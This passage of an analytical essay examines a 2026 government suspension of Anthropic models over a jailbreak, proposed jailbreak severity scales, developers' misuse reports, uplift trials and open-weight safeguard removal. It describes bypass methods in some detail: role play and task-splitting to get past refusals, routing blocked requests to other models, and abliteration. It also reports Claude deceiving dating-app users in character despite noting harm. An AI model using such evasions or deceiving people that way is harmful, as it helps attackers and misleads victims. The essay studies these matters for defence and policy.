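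Sacks also rejected the claim that the bypass wasn't serious. He argued that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. This is a fair point against a company that had advertised the danger of its own model. Anthropic was judging the jailbreak by what it had produced so far, but the government was concerned with everything the safeguards were meant to block. An official with a day to decide couldn't know how much further the technique would go, and a decision that was too lenient might have been hard to reverse.

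The weak part of the case is that Sacks assumed, without showing, that the bypass gave access to the cyberweapon. The published accounts describe only simple flaws and one demonstration. If officials had stronger evidence, they didn't publish it. Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

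Another official told Axios that other companies' models didn't pose the same threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. The official's explanation addresses Anthropic's complaint that the government had singled it out, but not the finding that those other models could do everything in the report.

### Stamos and the security profession

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to SC Media, the letter was addressed to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, when Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quoted Stamos: "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". He worried that American companies would stop building tools that help defenders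 find and repair flaws, while attackers used whatever tools they could get. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that the signatories also wanted the government to commit to a new process for assessing AI risk.

The letter supports Anthropic's conclusion but contradicts one of its premises. Kahn quotes the signatories as writing that Mythos-class models are good at finding and weaponizing flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", while Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The signatories' claim also undercuts their complaint that the government had taken away defenders' best capabilities, because if other models are nearly as good, defenders lost little when Fable disappeared. Both claims can be true only if Fable was better than its rivals at defensive work in general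 but no better at the particular task in the report. That is possible, but the letter's evidence is the professional experience of people who use these tools and had an interest in getting them back.

Stamos's judgement still carries weight because he is an outsider. He and his co-signatories are defenders, who would suffer if Fable made attacks much easier, but they thought the shutdown was the greater danger.

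### The remedy and its price

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter that Anthropic tuned to block one technique.

Anthropic says this new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that what occasionally gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies only to the technique in the Amazon report, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle untried wordings. The experiments on past-tense questions give some reason for caution about those.

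Anthropic admits that, with the fix, the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. Its own list classes these activities as benign, so the fix catches more of the work the company wants to allow. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found the same trade-off between blocking misuse and refusing harmless requests when they trained a model to refuse past-tense questions. Moussouris was partly right in predicting that any fix would weaken the model for defence, and complained in another post of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

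It is unclear how much the classifier improves safety. When it blocks a request, the service passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws. A user who repeats the Amazon experiment may therefore get much the same help from a different model. The classifier is useful only if the jailbreak would have extracted better help from Fable on harder code. That would give the government's concern some merit, but Anthropic played down the possibility in its defence. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the classifier did almost nothing for security.

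Other changes may prove more useful. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, building on its earlier work around the executive order of 2 June. It also set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock and invited researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* notes that the HackerOne programme is unpaid and that Anthropic's equivalent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons remains far more closed. The article attributes the difference to outside pressure, since the severity of the risk can't explain it.

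### Two scales for the severity of a jailbreak

During the dispute, officials and Anthropic had no shared measure of a jailbreak's severity. Software security has had one for years in CVSS, a standard that scores the severity of each flaw so that organizations know which to repair first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that any security problem nobody will ever fully solve needs such a standard.

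Anthropic published a draft in July 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a founding member, followed with version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* finds the two strikingly similar. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on its version before then. Both scales cover cyberattacks, and both have four axes:

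| Axis | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | From 0, nothing beyond existing tools, to 4, expert-level output or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | From 0, no improvement on existing tools, to 3, about what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Breadth (the Forum's "capability scope") | 0 if the technique works on only one vulnerability; higher for more targets, tasks and types of attack | From 0, one action or target, to 3, at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
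| Ease of weaponization ("ease of deployment") | Low if it takes skilled prompting and many retries; high if it works on the first or second try | From 0, an expert must steer it, to 3, a novice gets an automated attack with little effort |
| Discoverability ("ease of discovery") | From 0, months of specialist work or a secret kept by a trusted reporter, to the full score for a public technique | From 0, great expense or privileged access, to 3, anyone can look it up |

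In Anthropic's draft, capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help an expert hacker or only a beginner, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the user must be with language models. A jailbreak might help an expert hacker enormously but require a prompting specialist to use.

Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the sum into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Addition makes sense on a scale like that. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each point on any axis triples the danger. Then

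danger = 3^(gain + breadth + ease + discoverability) = 3^gain × 3^breadth × 3^ease × 3^discoverability

so adding the scores amounts to multiplying the factors. But a score of zero gives 3^0, which is 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. A jailbreak that offered an attacker no advantage could therefore still get a high total by being easy and famous. Anthropic prevents this with a separate rule: if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

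The Forum groups capability gain and scope under severity and the other two axes under likelihood, then adds the two to get a rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest. Developers should still handle a jailbreak that scores zero on this scale through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

#### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell as an example of uplift that has since vanished. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, the capability gain would have been high, so the assessor would have gone on to the other axes. If the technique had worked only on Log4Shell, its breadth would have been zero, which would have held down the total. But the total is only a minimum, and Anthropic lets assessors raise the level for reasons the rubric doesn't cover. One of its examples is a new, hard-to-find critical flaw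 in widely used software, even if the technique behind it was narrow, and Log4Shell in 2021 fits that description well.

If the same finding is assessed today, its capability gain is zero and the assessor stops there. The jailbreak is rated CJS-0 even if it is public and works on a complete beginner's first attempt. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but the rating differs because the attacker's alternatives have changed.

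#### Scoring the Amazon technique

The Amazon technique would rate as severe on three of the four axes. It took no skill with language models, the press had described it within days, and it worked on several flaws. Its overall rating therefore depends on the fourth axis, capability gain. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right and complete, the gain is zero and the jailbreak rates CJS-0. The rating could be near the top, however, if the same wording would have extracted flaws that only Mythos can find.

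The scale would probably not have settled the argument in June, because the two sides disagreed about this axis and Anthropic itself had run the tests. But it would have made clear which experiment they needed, and CAISI could have run that experiment while the model was still online.

Like any measure of marginal risk, both scales are also limited because their baseline includes other companies' models. If a competitor releases a model as capable as Mythos with poor safeguards, every jailbreak of Fable 5 becomes less severe on these scales, although the world has become more dangerous. A developer can infer from a low rating that repairing the jailbreak can wait, but a government can't infer that the abilities involved are harmless.

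### Judging a safeguard by one failure

Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one. This sounds self-serving, but it follows from an ordinary rule about evidence:

odds that a safeguard is weak, after a failure = odds before × (chance of such a failure if weak ÷ chance if strong)

Anthropic suspects that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow bypass, and the tests of deployed systems support that. If so, testers are almost certain to find a narrow bypass whether a system is weak or strong, so finding one barely changes the odds that the system is weak. A universal jailbreak is better evidence. If a fixed set of attacks would produce one in 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, finding one multiplies the odds that the system is weak by nine.

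Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards in about two days with an everyday request, after outside testers had spent thousands of hours on the same safeguards. That would have been damning if the refusal had been protecting something dangerous. It is less damning in the margin, where Anthropic expects some requests to get through. It would still be useful to know whether the earlier testers missed the technique or found it and thought it harmless.

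The case can't show that Fable's safeguards were good, either, because there may be serious jailbreaks that nobody reported alongside the minor one that was found. It also doesn't show whether the suspension prevented any attacks. Neither side has identified an attack that used the technique, but the model was public for only about three days before the order, and that much time could easily pass without known harm even if the safeguards were poor.

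The suspension is also a poor guide to how governments will usually respond to a jailbreak, because the administration and Anthropic were already in conflict. With a friendlier company, the same report might have led only to a phone call and a patch. Earlier in 2026 the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the suspension. But an unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as its reviewer had made things worse, because the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce.

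## Records of actual misuse

Most evidence of actual misuse comes from developers' reports on users they have banned, whereas jailbreak tests measure what someone could get out of a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and OpenAI has published similar reports since 2024. Lawsuits and news reports add a few cases that reached the police.

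### Requests that looked like ordinary work

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

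The hackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs, to search networks for weak points, write code to exploit them, try stolen passwords and sort through stolen data. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the hackers claimed to be employees of legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. This was a mosaic attack of the kind Glukhov and colleagues had described in 2023. It was also a jailbreak in the broad sense, but a simple one, since Anthropic says the key was role play.

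Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. These figures measure the labour the group saved, which isn't the same as uplift. The group relied mostly on standard open-source hacking tools, and a state could presumably have hired more people to run them. Claude also made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its claims.

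Anthropic eventually detected the group because of its volume of activity. At the peak, Claude was handling several requests a second, for operations that continued over days. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities. This presumably protected some of the remaining targets, but it came too late for the organizations the group had already broken into.

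Fraud can be even harder to recognize from a single request. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to pose as people on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, the studio used more than 4,700 invented personas to send about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 people, who paid for more messages after using up their allowance. It also mixed in real people, at a ratio of about one to three, to take video calls and reduce suspicion.

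The studio didn't need a jailbreak, because its instructions resembled those of an ordinary companionship app. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but still answered in character. Anthropic says that the deception wasn't visible from inside any exchange. This slightly understates what safeguards could have detected, because the studio also instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated. A classifier could look for that instruction, although it would also flag honest role-play services whose users know they are talking to a machine. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

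The third case is extortion. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, used Claude to break into companies and copy their records. One of them used a stolen access token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The criminals also took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from a technology provider and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude refused any of this work. It banned the accounts and contacted the authorities and the victims.

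These were all familiar kinds of scheme. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) likewise notes that the romance scams and fake legal services in OpenAI's records follow long-standing tactics. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used the model to do its existing work faster and with fewer errors. Criminals therefore want much of the same help with writing, translation and programming from a chatbot that other users want.

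### What refusals achieved

Models refused requests in several of the recorded cases. When an Iranian operator building software to spy on people inside Iran openly asked Claude for malicious code, it refused nine out of ten requests. It was less consistent when he split the work into smaller web-development tasks over later sessions. He ended up with a program that recorded keystrokes, took screenshots and copied saved passwords. Laboratory experiments had found the same difference between open and split requests, and this case confirms that people outside laboratories exploit it.

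A company in Istanbul used Claude to build an election-manipulation service aimed mainly at Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts on X and a system for targeting voters by race and religion in all 222 constituencies. Claude refused several requests in full or in part, including one where it recognized a document as material for political defamation. The company then proposed milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. Anthropic found the account through its own monitoring and removed it. The fake accounts had spread material on several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that it had reached genuine communities.

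Refusals sometimes held. A Russian operative producing propaganda for a local radio station in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and he attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. He still got a usable article and the propaganda continued, but Claude had not helped to put particular people in danger. That was the safeguard's most important effect, and counting the case as a successful jailbreak would overlook it.

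Classifiers were stricter in biology, and users turned to other models. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude in countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform's developer had written software that sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. The developer had done this before Timm and colleagues warned in July that blocked users might try other models.

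Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, using only two of Anthropic's weakest models, which had less strict safeguards. Anthropic infers that the classifiers on its better models had kept the researcher away from them, and estimates that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help. If so, the safeguards reduced how much the researcher gained from the models but didn't stop the project. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and similar research can help in making vaccines, so these may not strictly be cases of misuse.

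### How review of usage finds what filters miss

A filter has to decide on one request or conversation at a time, while a reviewer can add up weak evidence from many. Suppose that an attacker is slightly more likely than an ordinary user to send a certain kind of request, by a factor of r. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, then

odds that the user is an attacker after n requests = odds before × rⁿ

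Suppose the odds that a user intends misuse start at 1 to 100,000, and each request multiplies them by 1.2. After one request the odds are 1.2 to 100,000, and blocking it would be absurd. After 80 such requests, none of them suspicious on its own, the odds are about 22 to 1, a probability of roughly 96%.

The same arithmetic explains why attackers spread their work over several accounts. If the 80 requests come from eight accounts, each account's odds rise only to about 6 to 100,000. Reviewers then have to link the accounts through evidence such as shared payment details, internet addresses or reused instructions. One man in Bangladesh, who produced fake news for supporters of an opposition party, rotated through 29 Claude accounts. He still exposed himself, because his program was called "fake_news_3.py" and always requested the same batch of 15 headlines and three stories.

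Evidence from outside the service can also show that separate requests belong to one operation. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a set of supposedly independent news websites publishing almost identical articles within three minutes of one another. About 70 such sites shared the same hosting, and the company traced them to a French advertising agency with one Claude account. Each article on its own was slanted political news, which a model can't reasonably refuse to write.

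Review works less well when attackers imitate a profession. Real security testers routinely scan networks and try out passwords, so even many such requests barely help reviewers distinguish a tester from a hacker posing as one. Reviewers need to know whether the target agreed to the test. Anthropic blocks this work on Fable 5 for everyone because it lacks the same information.

Companies that build on Claude connect to it with digital keys, which attackers can steal. Reviewers then see a history that belongs mostly to an honest customer, and blocking the account punishes that customer as well as the thief. The extortionists stole a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. A French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, which mixed his traffic with their owners'. The platform that served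 the virologists instead hid its content by going through a service under which Anthropic keeps no records of conversations.

Developers also depend on one another and on outsiders to detect misuse. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its 2026 report through tips, one from investigators who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner and the other from OpenAI, which had seen a banned operator return to its service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such activity is seldom limited to one platform and that operators may use different models at different stages. Each company therefore sees only part of an operation, and that part may look harmless.

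### What a ban stops

A ban works best against someone who needs the model and can't easily regain access. The developer behind the virology platform regained it within days, then had Claude write much of the code for sending biology questions to more permissive models. He presented this work as a fix for excessive refusals.

A ban can also come after the model has already helped. In Yemen, a group developing guided rockets used several copies of Claude as a team of software engineers. Safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but the group hid the purpose of the software and split the work over many sessions. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude.

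Some crimes hardly require a model. Someone planning a shooting may talk to a chatbot about it for months, but a ban would take away little that they need. The conversations then matter mainly as a warning, which is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it.

### When developers tell the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed two members of her family and then six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. OpenAI's review of usage had identified her ChatGPT account, and the company banned it in June 2025, about eight months before the attack. CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) quotes the company as saying it found the account through automated tools and human investigation.

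OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about the shooter's account but decided against it, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Its rule at the time for telling police, quoted by Seek Your Sounds, required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". She evaded OpenAI's ban with a second account, which the company discovered only after the police had published her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

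How clear the warning was is disputed. British Columbia's complaint, summarized in Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), alleges that the staff who read the conversations thought she posed a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but that OpenAI's leaders declined. Victims and their families make similar claims in their lawsuits. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, denies the suits' allegation that its head of global affairs took part in the decision. No court has ruled on these claims. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologized for the failure to alert the police.

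The Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT aren't public, so outsiders can't tell what she asked, whether ChatGPT refused any requests or whether its answers helped her. News accounts don't mention a jailbreak. The plaintiffs' lawyer says the chatbot was helping to plan murders, and British Columbia alleges that it reinforced her violent ideas. OpenAI gave the records to the police after the shooting, but *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company wouldn't give them to the province.

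OpenAI defended its high threshold for reporting users to the police by arguing that an unexpected visit can be distressing and by citing the user's privacy. Many people write about violence because they are angry, frightened or working on a novel. Since attackers are rare, reporting every account flagged by an automated system would send the police mostly to harmless people. This argument against reporting is weaker if, as the lawsuits allege, trained reviewers had read the conversations and singled out this user, because such a user is much more likely to be dangerous than one flagged only by the system.

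Requiring imminent danger also seems a poor fit for this kind of evidence, because a chatbot company may learn of a plan months before anyone acts on it, when the police would have the most time to intervene. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI's privacy policy already allowed the company to share data with the authorities to protect the public, but left the decision up to OpenAI.

OpenAI has since changed its rules and says that under the new ones it would have referred this user's messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). The company says it has also improved its detection of banned users who return, according to Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026). One tragedy isn't enough to determine the right threshold for reporting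 users to the police, because that depends on how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed whose owners never hurt anyone, and on what the police would have done with a report.

Developers are much vaguer about their cooperation with the authorities on hacking and influence operations. Anthropic told the authorities about GTG-1002 while still investigating it, but for most of its later cases it says only that it shared information "where appropriate". Outsiders can't tell from this which cases the authorities heard about, or whether anyone was arrested.

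### How far the record can be trusted

The published cases are a small and unusual selection. OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, contains ten. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, but described only a few such operations in detail. It says its case studies "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. Readers of these reports will therefore overestimate how much misuse is done by spies and underestimate how much is petty fraud.

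Misuse reports make refusals and classifiers look weaker than they are, because someone who gives up after one refusal doesn't become a case study. Nearly every case therefore involves a user who got something past the model or its filters. The reports also make account review look more reliable than it is, because they can't include operations that nobody detected.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much they miss, and a rise in the number of cases could mean more misuse or better detection. Ecologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake, and they solve it by catching fish twice and seeing how many turn up both times. For misuse, the estimate would be

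total operations ≈ (found by the developer × found by outsiders) / found by both

If a developer had found 40 operations and outside investigators had independently found 10, including 5 that the developer had also found, the estimated total would be about 80, and the developer would have missed about half. The true total would probably be higher, because conspicuous operations are easier for everyone to find. Anthropic's two outside tips show that its own monitoring misses some operations or finds them late, but they can't be used to estimate the total this way unless we also know how many operations outsiders found that the company already knew about.

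Companies also write these reports about themselves, and a dramatic case makes the company look vigilant and its model look powerful. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that nobody can verify Anthropic's claims. The complaint is partly true, since the 80% to 90% figure for GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic alone, but some other cases have independent support. Microsoft had published a report on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage group, and journalists had described one surveillance company's product three years before Anthropic banned an account it linked to the company.

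A company's admissions of failure deserve more trust than the successes it reports. Anthropic had little to gain from revealing that Claude stayed in character with seriously ill people on a fraudulent dating app. But a company chooses which failures to admit. OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge user became public only after the shooting, and it would probably have remained unknown if she had never attacked anyone.

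The best-protected models hardly appear in the record. Anthropic says that none of its misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one case of copying by a rival, and it credits their cyber safeguards with greatly reducing harmful use. The near-absence of cases is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners. The report would also omit any misuse of Fable that Anthropic failed to detect.

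Deterrence rarely leaves evidence, but Anthropic has reported one case. It says the Chinese developer Zhipu wanted to train its own model on American models' answers to hacking problems. Zhipu tried Fable first and gave up after the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic is describing a competitor, and copying a model is different from using it to attack someone. If the account is accurate, Fable's safeguards led a well-funded, technically skilled organization to abandon that model, but it could still use others.

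## How much harm a safeguard can prevent: uplift trials and open-weight models

When Fable's safeguards spoiled Zhipu's results, they denied the company only the help it couldn't get from the two models it used instead. Safeguards prevent harm only if the blocked help would have been useful and the user can't find it elsewhere. A rough formula combines these two conditions with the reliability of the safeguard:

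share of successful misuse prevented = b × (1 − 1/U) × (1 − e)

b is the share of would-be misusers the safeguard blocks, U is the uplift (the chance of success with the model divided by the chance without it), and e is the share of blocked users who get equally good help elsewhere. The formula assumes the same number of people attempt the crime either way and all of them would use the model if they could.

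Suppose a safeguard blocks 90% of misusers. If the model makes success ten times as likely and nobody can get the same help elsewhere, the safeguard prevents 81% of successes. If the model makes success only 1.4 times as likely, the same safeguard prevents 26%. If the uplift is tenfold but nine in ten blocked users can get the same help elsewhere, it prevents 8%. Jailbreak tests provide information about the share of misusers a safeguard blocks, but not about the model's uplift or the share of blocked users who can get the same help elsewhere.

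### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of uplift in biology. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

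The tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Participants worked alone and knew only the goal of each task. They had to find out how to reach it and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%).

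So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the internet group's actual success rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The other results slightly favour the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded with models than without. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models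 might have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. If people had no alternatives to the model, a perfect safeguard would prevent about 30% of successes at such a task at the central estimate, and about 62% at the top of the interval.

Written tests suggest much greater abilities than the trial did. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, at writing laboratory protocols and at troubleshooting experiments. This is compatible with the trial's results, because experts write the test questions, and novices often don't know what to ask. The models in the trial gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for DNA assembly they frequently produced wrong sequences and suggested the wrong materials, which a novice may not notice.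 Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining the materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps together. The models are also more than a year old, and the participants had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. I think it is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't give novices the skills of a virologist, but weak evidence about what a current model would do for a trained biologist.

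In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant uplift, although it hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, but it covers more capable users, who could recognize a wrong sequence.

### Tasks a model can do by itself

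The user's own skill matters less in hacking than in laboratory work, where someone has to do the pipetting. In hacking, the model can carry out the steps as well as describe them.

AISI measures this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with built-in flaws. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from AISI, describes a range called The Last Ones, in which a model has to take over a fictional company's network of about 20 machines in 32 steps. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, have done best on such tests. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI considers the gains made by GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier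 Mythos model, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

A range has no human participants and no comparison group, so it is not an uplift trial. But a model that can finish 20 hours of expert work by itself could give very large uplift to someone who can't do any of that work, provided it performs as well on real networks. Whether it would is uncertain, because the ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The GTG-1002 hackers, who used an older Claude model with human supervision, got into only a handful of about 30 real targets.

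So U can be close to 1 for a novice in a laboratory and very large for a novice attacking a poorly defended network. A developer with one budget for biological and cyber safeguards would prevent more successful misuse by novices if it spent the money on cyber safeguards. But a successful biological attack could do far more damage, which may justify spending it on biological safeguards instead.

### The marginal-risk method

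*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to assess the marginal risk of open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of this assessment.

A recent test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, makes a good example. Software projects often publish a repair in their code before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Applied to this case, the method would go as follows:

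1. Specify the threat. A criminal attacks Firefox users between the publication of a repair and the arrival of the update.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. A skilled person can already compare the old code with the new and work out the flaw, so the risk isn't zero.
3. Examine the existing defences. Automatic updates protect most users eventually, but can't help before the update ships.
4. Produce evidence of the added risk. Lee's result shows that the attack is feasible and fairly cheap. One would also need to know what a human expert charges for the same work, and whether a closed model would do it despite its safeguards.
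5. Work out how hard the added risk is to defend against. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could ship updates sooner or publish repairs later.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether an attack that works in a test would work on ordinary people's computers.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research at the time could not establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also found that people disagreed about the risk partly because studies covered different steps and made different assumptions. Someone who shows that a model answers questions about dangerous viruses has begun the fourth step without doing the second. Hong's trial did both, because its internet group showed what people could do without a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations of open-weight models still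 don't systematically compare the models with existing tools.

The method can also miss risk that builds up over successive releases. If each new open-weight model raised the risk by 10% over the tools already available, each would look nearly harmless, but after ten releases the risk would be about 2.6 times (1.1^10) what it was at the start. Assessors can avoid this by also comparing each model with the tools available at a fixed date in the past. A comparison on the day of release can miss what users later do to a model, since they can train it further and connect it to new tools.

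### Safeguards that users can remove

The developer's classifiers, account review and bans don't apply to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. A company that offers the model as a service can add its own safeguards, but an attacker doesn't have to use that service. The developer can't withdraw the model, because anyone with a copy can keep it and pass it on. Microsoft and Nvidia conclude in a joint paper, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable".

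A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, which is stored in its weights, but users can change those weights. Further training can undo the refusal training, as Qi and colleagues showed with Llama-2. Users can also apply abliteration, which finds and cancels the internal patterns a model uses to identify harmful requests. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes a test in which the British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism scores models out of 100 on how consistently they refuse to help a terrorist. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 as released and about 3 after abliteration.

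The Llama result applies to other open-weight models too. A team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI could tamper with all 21 open-weight models it tested, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Users who lack the skill to do this themselves can find models advertised as uncensored or without safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 such entries on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. These tests measure what a model will answer, though, and Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists were using such models, apart from one extremist chatbot.

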